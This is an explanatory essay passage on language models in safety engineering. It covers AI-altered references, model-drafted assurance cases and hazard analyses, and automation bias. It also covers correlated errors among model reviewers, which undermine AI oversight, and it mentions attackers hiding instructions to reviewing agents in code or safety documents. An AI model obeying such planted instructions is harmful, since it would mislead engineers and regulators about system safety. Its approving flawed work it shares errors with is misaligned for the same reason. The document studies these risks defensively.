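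The mistake was evident from one link, which supposedly led to a Microsoft page about a Russian hacking group and contained the name "APT29". Many companies use that name, but Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard. A reporter on the story who posts as hatr noted that Microsoft is strict about this and has published its naming rules. A language model trained on thousands of web addresses could easily produce a plausible one with the usual name. Dietrich said one click would have been enough to catch the mistake.

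ENISA accepted responsibility for what it called deficiencies. It said that people had made mistakes, that staff had used AI for minor editorial changes, and that the AI had altered some valid links. It maintained that the findings were still valid, according to dts Nachrichtenagentur.

If ENISA is right, its analysts worked from real sources and a tool later damaged the addresses, so the statements could be well founded even though readers could not check them. If a model supplied the references after the text was written, some statements may never have had a source. The APT29 link fits both explanations, since a model could have rewritten a real address or invented a new one. An earlier draft with the original links would show which explanation is right for each footnote.

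The corrected edition's change log has two entries, for December 2025 and January 2026, and both consist only of the words "References edited". Someone who relied on the October version would have to compare all the footnotes to find out which had changed. The acknowledgements include thanks to several European networks for their "feedback and validation". Those reviewers may have concentrated on the findings and assumed that someone else had opened the links.

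New rules followed in April 2026. ENISA (2026) requires people to check references and footnotes before publication, acknowledge any use of AI and, where possible, keep a record of the prompts. Staff may use AI to proofread but may not copy its output directly into public documents, and the rule explicitly covers editing and translation. This is sensible because people tend to check a proofread text less carefully than a newly written one. A prompt record shows what someone asked the tool to do, but not which links it changed. To find those changes, staff need to compare the text before and after, which ordinary software does in seconds.

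### What automatic checks catch

Retrieval does reduce the number of invented sources, because the model receives real documents and can cite their names. In an opinion article, George (2026), in *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, calls it the design choice most associated with lower rates of fabrication. She wants governments to check every reference in AI-assisted reports, much as they audit accounts, and points out that academic publishers already screen references automatically. Different checks find different problems:

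| Automatic check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Open every link | Dead or garbled addresses | A working page about something else |
| Compare title, author and date with a catalogue | Invented or badly cited papers | Problems with internal reports that no catalogue lists |
| Search the cited document for the stated number | A leak rate of 10,500 where the source has 5,500 | A safety limit that the text presents as an operating range |
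| Compare the cited issue with the project's current list | A superseded test report | A current report about another configuration |

The checks also raise false alarms. A genuine page may have moved, and a search for "5.5" finds nothing in the source even though the text correctly gives the leak rate as 5.5 litres a second. An alarm of the first kind takes a reader a minute to check, but if there are hundreds, people may start to ignore the tool.

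Checking only that references exist can miss many errors. George cites a 2023 study in which 18% of GPT-4's references were to works that did not exist, and 24% of the rest contained substantive errors. Out of 100 references, the check would catch 18 but miss about 20 faulty ones among the remaining 82. For GPT-3.5 the shares were 55% and 43%, so the check would catch 55 and miss about 19 among the remaining 45. GPT-4 invented far fewer sources, but about as many faulty references would pass the check. Today's models and search tools are much better, so these rates are out of date.

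Citation checks miss uncited sentences and any hazards that the document leaves out. A reference can also be accurate but point to a bad test, such as GS Yuasa's.

Reviewers who cannot trace everything can check a random sample to find out whether a document has a widespread problem. With 26 bad footnotes among 492, someone who opened 20 at random would have had about a two in three chance of finding at least one, and opening 60 would have raised it to about 97%. Sampling is much less likely to catch a single error. If a chapter has 200 referenced values and only the leak rate is wrong, a sample of 20 will miss it nine times out of ten, so an engineer has to trace every safety limit.

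## Safety arguments and hazard analyses written by language models

Most safety arguments claim that the design deals with each hazard on a list. Such an argument is sound only if the list is complete, which nobody can fully prove. Tracing every number to its source does not reveal a hazard missing from the list.

Siddique points out that some failures are discovered only through incidents, often years after the design is final, and that five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees for the same system. In practice, reviewers look for a systematic search for failures by people who know how the system is used, with a record of what they ruled out and why.

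It is much easier to check that a safety argument uses correct notation than to check that it is true. Engineers often draw safety arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), where "goals" are claims, "strategies" explain how a claim divides into smaller ones, and "solutions" are evidence. Software can confirm that every goal leads to evidence and that no box is left unconnected, without any information about the system.

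### A pump controller with a missing hazard

Suppose that a controller runs the electric pump that fills a town's water tower, and a language model drafts this argument:

- **Main claim:** The controller keeps the pump acceptably safe during operation and maintenance.
- **Strategy:** Show that the controller deals with each hazard in the hazard analysis.
  - **Overflow:** The controller stops the pump before the tower overflows. Evidence: water-level test.
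  - **Dry running:** The controller stops the pump if the supply runs out, before the motor overheats. Evidence: dry-running test.
  - **High pressure:** The controller stops the pump if the outlet pressure passes its limit. Evidence: pressure test.

Suppose also that the tree is tidy, the references work, and engineers really ran all three tests and the controller passed. The controller still restarts the pump automatically after a power cut, and a technician who has opened the pump to clear a blockage could lose a hand when the power returns. The water company asked for the restart so that the tower would refill by itself, so it isn't a fault, and a test may well confirm that it works.

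A reviewer could write the defeater in one line: "Unless the pump restarts while somebody is working on it." This is an objection to the step from the three smaller claims to the main claim, not to the smaller claims themselves. The main claim covers maintenance, but all three hazards arise in normal operation.

The engineers could answer the defeater by fitting and testing a switch that technicians lock in the "off" position, then adding a fourth branch to the tree. They should also ask what else they missed, because the gap suggests that nobody searched the maintenance phase for hazards.

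### NASA's review of the evidence

A language model can write a tidy, tree-structured safety argument, and it might also suggest a defeater, which is a reason to doubt the argument. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) looked for evidence that models do this work well. The two NASA researchers had noticed growing interest in AI for certification, including at the FAA, and wanted to know "whether there was any science behind the buzz".

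The review found 14 works: four workshop papers, four preprints, three conference papers, two theses and a position paper. Seven proposed using models to write arguments, six to suggest defeaters and four to translate parts of an argument into formal logic, with some overlap. Only eight described testing whether the idea worked. They used three kinds of test, and some used more than one.

**Knowledge quizzes.** In four works, researchers asked models about the notation. One group asked 13 knowledge questions, such as how many elements a goal structure has, and made six requests for small samples, such as a goal with two sub-goals. Graydon and Lehman object that the answers are in online manuals, and warn against confusing a diagram with the thing it represents. A model could answer every quiz question correctly and still leave the restart out of the pump tree.

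**Replication of human work.** Six works checked whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had already written. The examples came from papers published before the models' training data was collected, so a model might have been repeating what it had seen. They were also small and academic, and nobody had shown that they were good examples to copy. Replication is also a flawed test when the human version has a gap, because a model that added the missing restart hazard to the pump tree would match the original less closely.

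**Comparison of models.** Researchers gave several models the same task, or tried several prompts, and ranked the results. They usually judged the output against a human example, so the weaknesses of replication apply too. A ranking can help someone choose a model, but the top-ranked model may still be inadequate.

Graydon and Lehman conclude that the studies "have not demonstrated efficacy", and that using models to write safety arguments and hazard analyses might reduce safety or fail to save money. The tools could still turn out to work, but the evidence is missing. The review dates from May 2025, so it covers old models, but higher scores from a newer model on the same tests would not fix the flaws in the tests' design.

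### Copying a safety case for a self-driving system

A 2025 replication test shows how much depends on the human example. In *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, Odu, Belle and Wang wrote a safety case by hand for part of an open-source self-driving system. It covered the component that predicts where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will go, and had 38 elements, including 15 goals, six strategies and five solutions.

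They then asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to produce the case, five times with each of two prompts. The short prompt named the component and the format. The long prompt also supplied argument templates, notation rules, a worked example from another system, and facts about Apollo, including material from the hand-written case. Three measures compared the results with the original, where 1 is a perfect match:

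| Average over five runs | Long prompt | Short prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.386 | 0.014 |
| BLEU (shared words and phrases) | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.82 | 0.212 |

The extra information clearly helped, though it contained part of the answer. None of the measures tests reasoning. For example, "The car will brake for a pedestrian" and "The car will not brake for a pedestrian" share almost all their words but have opposite meanings.

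A perfect copy would also have repeated some weaknesses in the original:

- To find malfunctions, the researchers combined each of five functions with the single word "wrongly". They did not try "late", and a correct prediction that arrives too late is not among the malfunctions they list.
- They assumed that every obstacle is a vehicle or a pedestrian and that all obstacles act independently, although drivers in a queue plainly react to each other.
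- They required the average error in predicted position to stay within 0.001 metres. Nobody can predict a pedestrian's steps to the millimetre.
- They cited integration tests with satisfactory results, but did not describe any tests.

Two of the paper's authors reviewed the hand-written case against nine criteria and gave it an average of 1.28, on a scale where 1 is "very high" and 5 is "very low". Odu and colleagues acknowledge that none of Apollo's developers had reviewed it. These gaps make the case a poor reference to grade against, though they do little harm in an academic demonstration.

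### Asking a model for doubts

Using a model to look for defeaters seems safer than having it write the argument, because an engineer considers each suggestion before it changes anything. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) tried this with GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. They gave the model one claim at a time from two assurance cases, with no other information about the systems. One case, with 61 claims and 103 known defeaters, covered the equipment that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams. The other, with six claims and 20 defeaters, covered a drone's battery.

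In both cases the model fully matched more than half of the known defeaters and partly matched over a third. The 17 it missed tended to be challenges to hidden assumptions. For example, one collider claim relied on the loss of a 10-megahertz signal to trigger a shutdown. The human analysts had asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, since a similar one might hide the loss, but the model did not raise this question.

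For the drone, the model also produced five reasonable defeaters that the researchers had overlooked. In one, the drone has to keep dodging interference, and the model gave the example of bird attacks, which do happen. Other suggestions were redundant or far-fetched, such as budget constraints, but Gohar and Lutz do not count these. The match rate is hard to interpret without that count, because a long enough list will include most of the known answers.

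*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) has better evidence about usefulness, from work first published in 2024. Reviewers rated 171 defeaters that a model had written for the collider case and for a car's adaptive cruise control. About 52% gave concrete information about what was wrong, where and why, and about 5% were beyond repair. Eight practitioners also used the method while developing assurance cases and adopted roughly 32% of the suggestions. Viger reports that only people found about 23% of the defeaters and only the model found about 30%.

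These results suggest that people and models notice different things. But eight practitioners is a small group, and the share of suggestions they adopted does not measure how important those suggestions were. Critical Systems Labs, whose staff worked with Viger, has since added the method to its commercial assurance-case tool.

Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, went back to the ratings and found that two reviewers often disagreed. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

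κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For the cruise control, the reviewers gave the same rating to the "why" part of 42 out of 75 defeaters, or 56%. Chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement, so kappa was −0.024. The highest kappa for any part of either case was 0.442.

The disagreement is less serious than it looks, because each reviewer rated only one of those 75 explanations as missing or unusable. They differed mainly over whether an explanation was specific or generic. Kappa also tends to be low when most ratings fall into one category. Still, the ratings were inconsistent enough that the choice of reviewer could affect which suggestions an organisation takes seriously.

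Rohlinger and colleagues propose training a program on the ratings where the reviewers agreed. The program would score consistently, but it would have no correct answers to learn from in the disputed cases, where help is most needed.

### Hazard analyses from language models

Results for hazard analysis are just as mixed. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) had an analyst discuss possible causes of hazards with ChatGPT, using three increasingly complex versions of a simple system. According to Siddique, 64% of the responses contained useful information.

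Siddique also cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues on hazard and operability studies of process plants. In such a study, engineers go through the plant one section at a time and combine words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with flow, pressure or temperature. Given "no flow" in a cooling pipe, for example, they ask what could block the pipe and what would overheat. Qi and colleagues tested four leading models, which Siddique does not name, and found that between 19% and 37% of the scenarios the models generated were valid.

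The two results are not directly comparable, because a response can contain something useful without being an entirely valid scenario. Neither figure measures how many hazards the models missed. If a plant has 50 serious hazards and a model lists ten of them with no mistakes, all of its scenarios are valid but it has missed 40 hazards.

HaGen, the aviation tool described earlier, comes from the August 2026 paper *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*. A user might ask it for a scenario in which an airliner is damaged on final approach in clear weather. The paper compares several ways of prompting and training models, and tests them with incident reports kept out of the training data. It concludes that the approach can be practical if experts review the output.

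It also notes that analysts need scenarios that are both credible and new. Past reports are a good check on whether a scenario is credible, but a scenario that closely resembles them is less likely to be new.

Most of these figures are too old to show how current models perform. GPT-3.5 and the 2023 version of ChatGPT are long out of date, and even the 2026 papers on assurance cases analyse text from GPT-4o or other models of its time. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of a 2026 model on a full-scale safety argument. Current models would probably match more of the known defeaters and write fewer invalid scenarios, but it is unknown how many important hazards they would still miss.

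### Telling model-written cases from human ones

If models leave recognisable traces in their arguments, reviewers could pick out model-written assurance cases for closer inspection. Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, collected 46 cases written by people and 217 by GPT-4o, and trained programs to tell them apart. They report an F1 score of about 0.94. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of model-written cases a program catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

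A high score was easy to get on this test set because GPT-4o had written 61 of the 72 cases. A program that always answered "model" would be right 85% of the time and have an F1 score of 0.92. The best programs did better than this, getting about 70 of the 72 right.

However, the programs may have detected something other than authorship. Of the 46 human cases, 39 were about drones and used a tree format that none of GPT-4o's cases used. The GPT-4o cases also had no links between their statements at first, and the researchers had GPT-4o add them later. Ikhwantri and Marijan acknowledge that the programs may have detected traces of that step.

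They also conclude that GPT-4o captured the content of human cases more reliably than their structure. In two datasets it matched 75% and 99% of the human statements, but its links between matched statements had F1 scores of only 0.50 and 0.18. However, the matching method pairs statements without a stated minimum similarity, so a model can score well by writing enough statements. The average similarity was about 0.1 or lower, which makes the claim about content doubtful.

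A better detector would still only identify the author. The human draft of the pump argument could have the same gap.

### Would the tools make systems safer?

Supporters of these tools can argue that models suggest some of the hazards people miss and experts discard the bad suggestions, so the final analysis is better than the one people would have produced alone.

People miss hazards, as the Boeing 737 crashes showed. The experiments also support the idea that models can suggest some of them, but a useful list of suggestions may lack the most important one. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, asked ChatGPT and Google's Gemini Pro for defeaters using claims from a real project report. In his judgement, the models found the general class to which the key defeater belonged, but not the defeater itself.

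Bloomfield also tried to estimate how many defeaters both models had missed, with a method that biologists use to count fish. If two lists of 40 defeaters have 23 in common, the estimated total is

40 × 40 / 23 ≈ 70

His full lists gave an estimate of about 70 defeaters. He calls the result "not meaningful", partly because the method assumes that the lists are independent, but the models learned from similar text. If both models tend to overlook the same defeaters, the true total will be higher than the estimate.

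Experts discard some bad suggestions, and Viger argues that any they keep do little harm. An invented defeater makes engineers too cautious by creating false doubt, whereas invented evidence gives them false confidence. This is a good reason to prefer using models to raise doubts over using them to write arguments.

But bad defeaters can create false confidence. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording the reasons for including or dismissing each one. In the pump example, a model might suggest 30 doubts about sensor accuracy but none about maintenance. A reader who sees that the engineers resolved all 30 may assume that somebody also considered maintenance.

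Even if experts judge every suggestion correctly, the analysis improves only if they search as hard as they would have without the model. As an invented example, suppose a system has 20 hazards. Engineers working alone find 16. A model, used separately, finds 12, including three that the engineers missed. The combined list has 19.

Now suppose the engineers start from the model's 12 hazards and, as Siddique warns, mostly check those. They find only three of the seven other hazards they would have found alone, so the total is 15, one fewer than without the model. Siddique describes an alternative in which engineers finish their own analysis before asking a model to look for gaps. Viger similarly wants models to support the manual search without replacing it, and found them especially useful as a check after a first pass.

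Graydon and Lehman doubt that the savings are large. They write that the thinking is the hard part and "you can't automate it away", so a model mostly saves typing. Typing out the pump argument might take an hour, but learning how technicians clear a blockage could take a day at the pumping station. Parasoft, which sells software-testing tools, replies that teams put a lot of effort into exporting test logs, labelling tables and drawing GSN diagrams by hand, and that models can draft this material if restricted to verifiable sources. That may save useful time, but a verifiable log of the three pump tests would not mention the technician.

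Graydon and Lehman also suggest comparing models with checklists. If a model has learned common patterns of defeaters, engineers could use a list of those patterns instead. "What happens when the power comes back?" is an obvious question for a pump checklist. Such a list is cheap and the same every time, and reviewers can see what it leaves out. But a model can respond to a particular design, and few drone checklists would include birds. None of the experiments above compared the two, so it is unknown what a model contributes beyond a good checklist.

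Bloomfield, who works with Rushby on tools for assurance cases, wants automation to reduce the work of handling large, complicated documents without losing the understanding people gain from struggling with the case itself. He does not claim that models can replace the thinking that produces this understanding. UK nuclear regulators treat the safety case as a way to demonstrate it.

One of his research tools takes a claim, a description of the system, the available evidence, possible defeaters and a set of "theories", which are reusable rules for breaking down a type of claim. The tool uses logical rules to assemble the argument and reports any unused evidence or components. Reviewers then concentrate on whether the theories are valid and apply to the system, and Bloomfield calls the rest "knitting". For the pump, a theory that required a hazard search in every phase of use would have exposed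 the gap in maintenance. If the theory lacked that requirement, every case built from it would have the same gap.

The tool needs claims in a formal language, so Bloomfield had Gemini Pro translate 285 claims from real safety cases. Translating them back showed a direct match for 101, minor differences for 148, and altered or lost meaning for 36, or about 13%. One lost the phrase "necessary to support safe operations". Translating back can also hide errors. If a model turned "the threat assessment was performed" into "the threat assessment is adequate", the return translation would repeat "adequate".

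Bloomfield warns that searching for defeaters with a model can be "somewhat addictive", produce too many to judge, and displace actual thinking. He still expects that engineers will one day have to justify not using AI, as they now have to justify using it.

Both he and the NASA researchers want better experiments. A fair experiment would give every team the same design and the same amount of time. Some teams would use a model, some a checklist and some neither. The experimenters would count how many known hazards each team found, then ask the engineers to explain how the system could fail. At least one known hazard should resemble the pump's restart, where every part works as designed.

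## Independent review by people and by other models

Somebody who had no part in drafting the pump argument might have asked who clears the blockages. Standards require this kind of second look, and they call the separation between the people who produce a piece of work and the people who check it independence. IEEE 1012, the verification standard mentioned earlier, distinguishes three kinds:

- **Technical:** The checkers took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem.
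- **Managerial:** The checkers answer to a different manager and decide for themselves what to examine and how.
- **Financial:** Somebody outside the development team controls the checkers' budget, so the project can't end an awkward investigation by cutting its funding.

Under DO-178C, a check is independent if someone other than the item's developer carries it out, and sometimes a tool can take that person's place. At Level A, 30 of the 71 objectives need an independent check, but at Level D only two of the 26 do. Under IEC 61508, the required separation increases with the integrity level, from a separate person at the lowest level to a separate organisation at the highest. Many projects also appoint an independent safety assessor, who examines the safety work and gives the customer or regulator an opinion on it.

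An assessor could meet most of these rules just by reading a finished document. For the pump, that would mean confirming that each of the three hazards has a test. An assessor who repeats the analysis would visit the pumping station, list the hazards before opening the supplier's list, and compare the two. That assessor would be much more likely to find the restart. The reviewers of the 787 battery worked for separate organisations, but each started from the previous one's analysis, and none of them caught the weak nail test.

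Language models can remove technical independence without anyone noticing. For example, a supplier might draft a hazard list with a model, and an assessor with a separate employer and budget might use the same model to look for gaps. The assessor appears fully independent but may miss the same hazards as the supplier.

### Why checking a draft differs from writing one

An engineer reviewing a draft list of a pump's hazards mostly checks whether the draft is right, while one starting from a blank page has to think about how the pump could hurt someone. One reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever figure or idea comes first. If the draft sorts hazards into overflow, dry running and high pressure, it encourages the reader to think about water and pressure rather than injuries to a technician's hands. A missing hazard is also harder to notice than a wrong statement, because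 nothing on the page points to it.

Omissions are harder to catch when there is more text to review. A reviewer with 40 hours can spend 15 minutes on each of 160 pages. If a tool produces 800 pages, the same reviewer has three minutes a page, and will probably use them to check what is written rather than look for what is missing.

Siddique turns these pressures into a mathematical model, in which the quality of an analysis is the share of all safety-critical issues that it identifies. Suppose that an engineer working alone finds 85% of them (q_h) and an AI tool finds 65% (q_AI). If the tool drafts first and the engineer reviews, the expected share is

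q_AI + (1 − q_AI) × r × q_h

where r is the fraction of the engineer's ability that survives reading the draft. Siddique calls the loss the "competence shadow" and multiplies four factors to get r:

- 0.8, because the draft's categories bring only 80% of the possible failures to mind
- 0.3, because only 30% of the effort goes into looking beyond the draft
- 0.7, because engineers drop some of their own findings when the tool did not share them
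- 0.6, because managers who see a draft appear in minutes cut the schedule, for example from 40 hours to 24

The product is about 0.10, so the result is

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68

Together, the engineer and the tool find 68% of the issues, 17 percentage points fewer than the engineer alone. Siddique compares this with three other ways of working:

| Way of working | Expected share of issues found |
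|---|---|
| The tool drafts and one engineer reviews | 68% |
| The engineers do the analysis and the tool only formats and cross-references | 84% |
| Three engineers and the tool work separately, then a lead analyst combines the results | 88% |
| One engineer finishes an analysis, then the tool looks for gaps | 90% |

Siddique chose the values as illustrations and did not measure them, so the table compares assumptions. It also compares one reviewer with three separate analysts. With three reviewers, the first formula gives 73%. With one analyst, the formula for separate work gives 84%, slightly less than the 85% the analyst finds alone. This part of the model needs correcting, because combining two lists can't remove a hazard from either.

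Under the first formula, the outcome depends partly on how capable the tool is, although Siddique also writes that it depends entirely on how people use the tool. If the tool found enough of the issues by itself, having it draft first would find more issues than the engineer working alone, even with the full competence shadow. Siddique puts the break-even point at 74%, but the stated values give about 84%, and nobody knows whether current models are above or below it.

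The basic warning holds without exact values. With a tool that finds 65% of the issues, a reviewer must keep about two-thirds of their normal ability to spot what it missed, or the team would do better without it. Siddique also advises assessors to ask who analysed what first, what evidence shows the tool is good enough to draft, and which hazards came from it. This advice is useful whatever the numbers are, because a hazard table that engineers thought hard about can look identical to one where they only tidied the tool's draft.

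### Experiments with human reviewers

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested automation bias in a national-security setting with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. The participants identified aircraft, received advice from either a human analyst or an algorithm, and could then change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If engineers behave the same way, a short introductory course could leave them more trusting than no course.

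Military training may reduce automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point did the same task in May 2025. They showed less automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. Fewer than half of the cadets invited volunteered, and the researchers can't prove that training caused the difference.

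Too little trust can also do harm. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the result. They also cite a literature review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a tool that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. People may therefore review the output of better models less carefully.

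These experiments concern a choice between a few visible answers, which is easier than noticing that a hazard is missing from an analysis. They also do not test the effect of fluent text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that people generally overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers, and that longer explanations raised their confidence even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. A wordy safety analysis could likewise raise the confidence of a reviewer who has no other way to judge it.

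In a 2023 study by Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 47 people did security-related programming tasks, some with an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe that it was secure. Codex is long obsolete and current tools write much better code, so the study is now mainly evidence that people can be overconfident in code they write with an AI assistant.

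Siddique cites a field experiment in which 758 business consultants did 19 percentage points worse with AI help on a task outside the AI's abilities. It is hard for a safety team to know in advance which tasks are outside an AI's abilities.

Experiments on safety work itself mostly count errors in the model's output. Siddique summarises one in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe commands that ChatGPT (GPT-4) had listed for a hazard analysis. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes software for a hazard analysis method called STPA and examines how many generated items a requirements engineer will accept as valid. It suggests that a model could help engineers overcome their confirmation bias, which is plausible, but the share of items they accept can't show this. No one measured how many of the draft's errors the nuclear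 analysts at Idaho National Laboratory caught, either.

### Models that review assurance cases

If people struggle to check so much text, a model could do some of the checking, as in the Energy Department's plan for an agent that compares documents with regulatory guidance. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) review four assurance cases, for a drug infusion pump, a messaging server and two vehicle systems. Each model judged each case against four criteria, using each of three kinds of prompt five times, giving 960 reviews.

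Some of the comments were good. DeepSeek-R1 flagged that nothing supported the claim that the infusion pump's designers had dealt with overinfusion. On the Baidu Apollo case described earlier, it queried whether one set of operating logs could support two different claims. But all four models sometimes invented content or overlooked claims that were marked as undeveloped in the case. In the infusion pump case, two claims had the same label, G3, and Gemini reported that neither had support, although one did.

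The models also gave each case an overall mark from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). Their agreement on individual marks was about what chance would produce, with values from −0.16 to 0.15 on a version of kappa for several raters. Their average marks were still similar, mostly around 3. A team that averaged the four marks would therefore get a stable number even though the models agreed little.

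The researchers avoided one flaw criticised in the NASA review by not grading the reviews on their similarity to a human example. But they had no list of the real faults in the cases, so the study can't show what share of those faults the models found. One expert rated all 960 reviews, so the ratings show only how useful the comments looked to that person. DeepSeek-R1's highest-rated comments were about notation, which ordinary software can check.

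### When two reviewers miss the same faults

Suppose that two reviewers each miss 30% of the faults in a document. If they err independently, the second misses 30% of whatever the first missed, so together they miss

0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09

or 9%. But some faults may be hard for both. If the second misses 80% of what the first missed, the result is

0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24

Suppose a document has 100 faults and the first reviewer catches 70. If the second reviewer's misses are independent of the first's, the second catches 21 more and nine remain. If the two tend to miss the same faults, the second might catch only six more, leaving 24 faults where someone who assumed independence would expect nine.

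Models tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. This figure isn't comparable with the 80% above, because it doesn't measure how often both models are wrong. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made them, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. Kim and colleagues also showed that a model grading others marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given that answer itself.

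The pattern holds for recent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pairs of answers and asked which was better. Each was right more than 90% of the time on one dataset, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.56, where 0 would mean no connection and 1 a perfect match. For n judges, the researchers estimate the equivalent number of independent judges as

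n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which gives 3/2.12, or about 1.4 for these three. For two reviewers who each miss a share m of the faults, the same kind of correlation implies a joint miss rate of

m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

With m at 0.3 and ρ at 0.56, the result is 21%, not far from the pessimistic case above. But choosing the better of two answers is a different task from finding faults in a safety case, so the correlation for finding faults could be higher or lower.

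Hossain and colleagues found that adding weaker models to a panel gave more independent votes and slightly more accurate verdicts. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and their majority vote was right 90.0% of the time on the same dataset. Adding five small models raised these figures to 3.8 and 91.5%. But GPT, Claude and Grok did better by themselves, at 93.3%.

A second opinion can be useful even when it shares some errors with the first. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Yet letting three programs vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and about two-thirds of the possible trios had no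 failures. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems. Voting achieved less than half of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when all the programs came from one model.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the failures to difficult or ambiguous passages in the specification. The same could easily happen in a review. If the description of the pump omits maintenance, every model that reads it lacks that information, whichever company trained it.

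### A second model as reviewer

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two fresh reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But this was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, not from its being a different model. A cheaper model from another company, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

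Song's audit of the data shows why review findings need to be traceable to a model's output. In one set of 30 reviews, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song could not confirm that a model had produced them, so excluded the whole set. The other reviews by the original model also lack their raw output, which weakens the comparison.

A reviewer can also make good work worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote a program for each of 116 tasks and another corrected it without running it. Claude Opus 4.7's corrections raised the share of GPT-5.5's programs that passed hidden tests from 71.6% to 89.7%. When GPT-5.5 corrected Claude's programs, the share fell from 91.4% to 82.8%, because it fixed three programs and broke 13. Safety teams can avoid this particular damage by having the second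 model list suspected errors and leaving any changes to an engineer.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further, arguing that coding agents supersede human inspection and proposing that several agents must agree before a change goes in. It concedes that a model may overlook the same weaknesses it tends to write, and that it may approve a change where an unsure person would usually admit doubt. It also warns that an attacker can hide instructions to the reviewing agent in the code. A dishonest supplier could do the same in a safety document. The case for agent review is stronger for code, where tests can expose a bad approval within minutes, than for a hazard list, where the first sign of a mistake might be an accident.

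### What could make review work better

The strongest argument is for having reviewers do their own analysis before they see the draft, but the evidence for this is only indirect. Siddique cites an experiment in which people relied less on AI advice when the software forced them to think first. Horowitz and Kahn's participants all gave an answer before they saw any advice, so their experiment can't show whether that order helps. Nobody appears to have tested whether the order matters when safety engineers work on a real hazard analysis. An organisation could start with part of the work, for example by having one engineer list the maintenance hazards before seeing the draft.

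In a milder version, the tool prompts the reviewer. *Who Analyses the Analyser* (2026) describes a hazard analysis tool instructed to ask the engineer, after each major section, which items to add, remove or explain further. The tool may also state that it could have missed hazards in a named area. These prompts are easy to add, but they may steer the engineer towards areas the model has already identified, and people soon learn to click past a question that appears every time.

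Planting errors in a document shows how well a particular reviewer detects them. Song and other researchers have tested models this way, and a safety team could do the same with its own staff. Ten errors are too few, because a reviewer who finds seven of them could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. With 70 out of 100, the range narrows to between 60% and 79%. The errors must also resemble real ones. Changing 5,500 to 10,500 tests whether reviewers compare numbers with the source, but testing whether they notice omissions requires deleting a real hazard from the list. Whoever plants the errors needs to record them and restore the original before anyone uses the document.

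Checking by a different method often catches more errors than adding a second reader. A test on a rig can expose a wrong closing time that reviews by ten models would miss, and Bozzano and colleagues found an error in SAE's published brake example by rebuilding it as mathematical models. But switching to a new kind of tool doesn't always change the method. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a separate type of AI judge and found that the language models also made nearly all of that judge's confident errors. The reason is unclear, though disagreement among the human raters may have contributed. For the pump, the useful change of method is to watch a technician clear a blockage.

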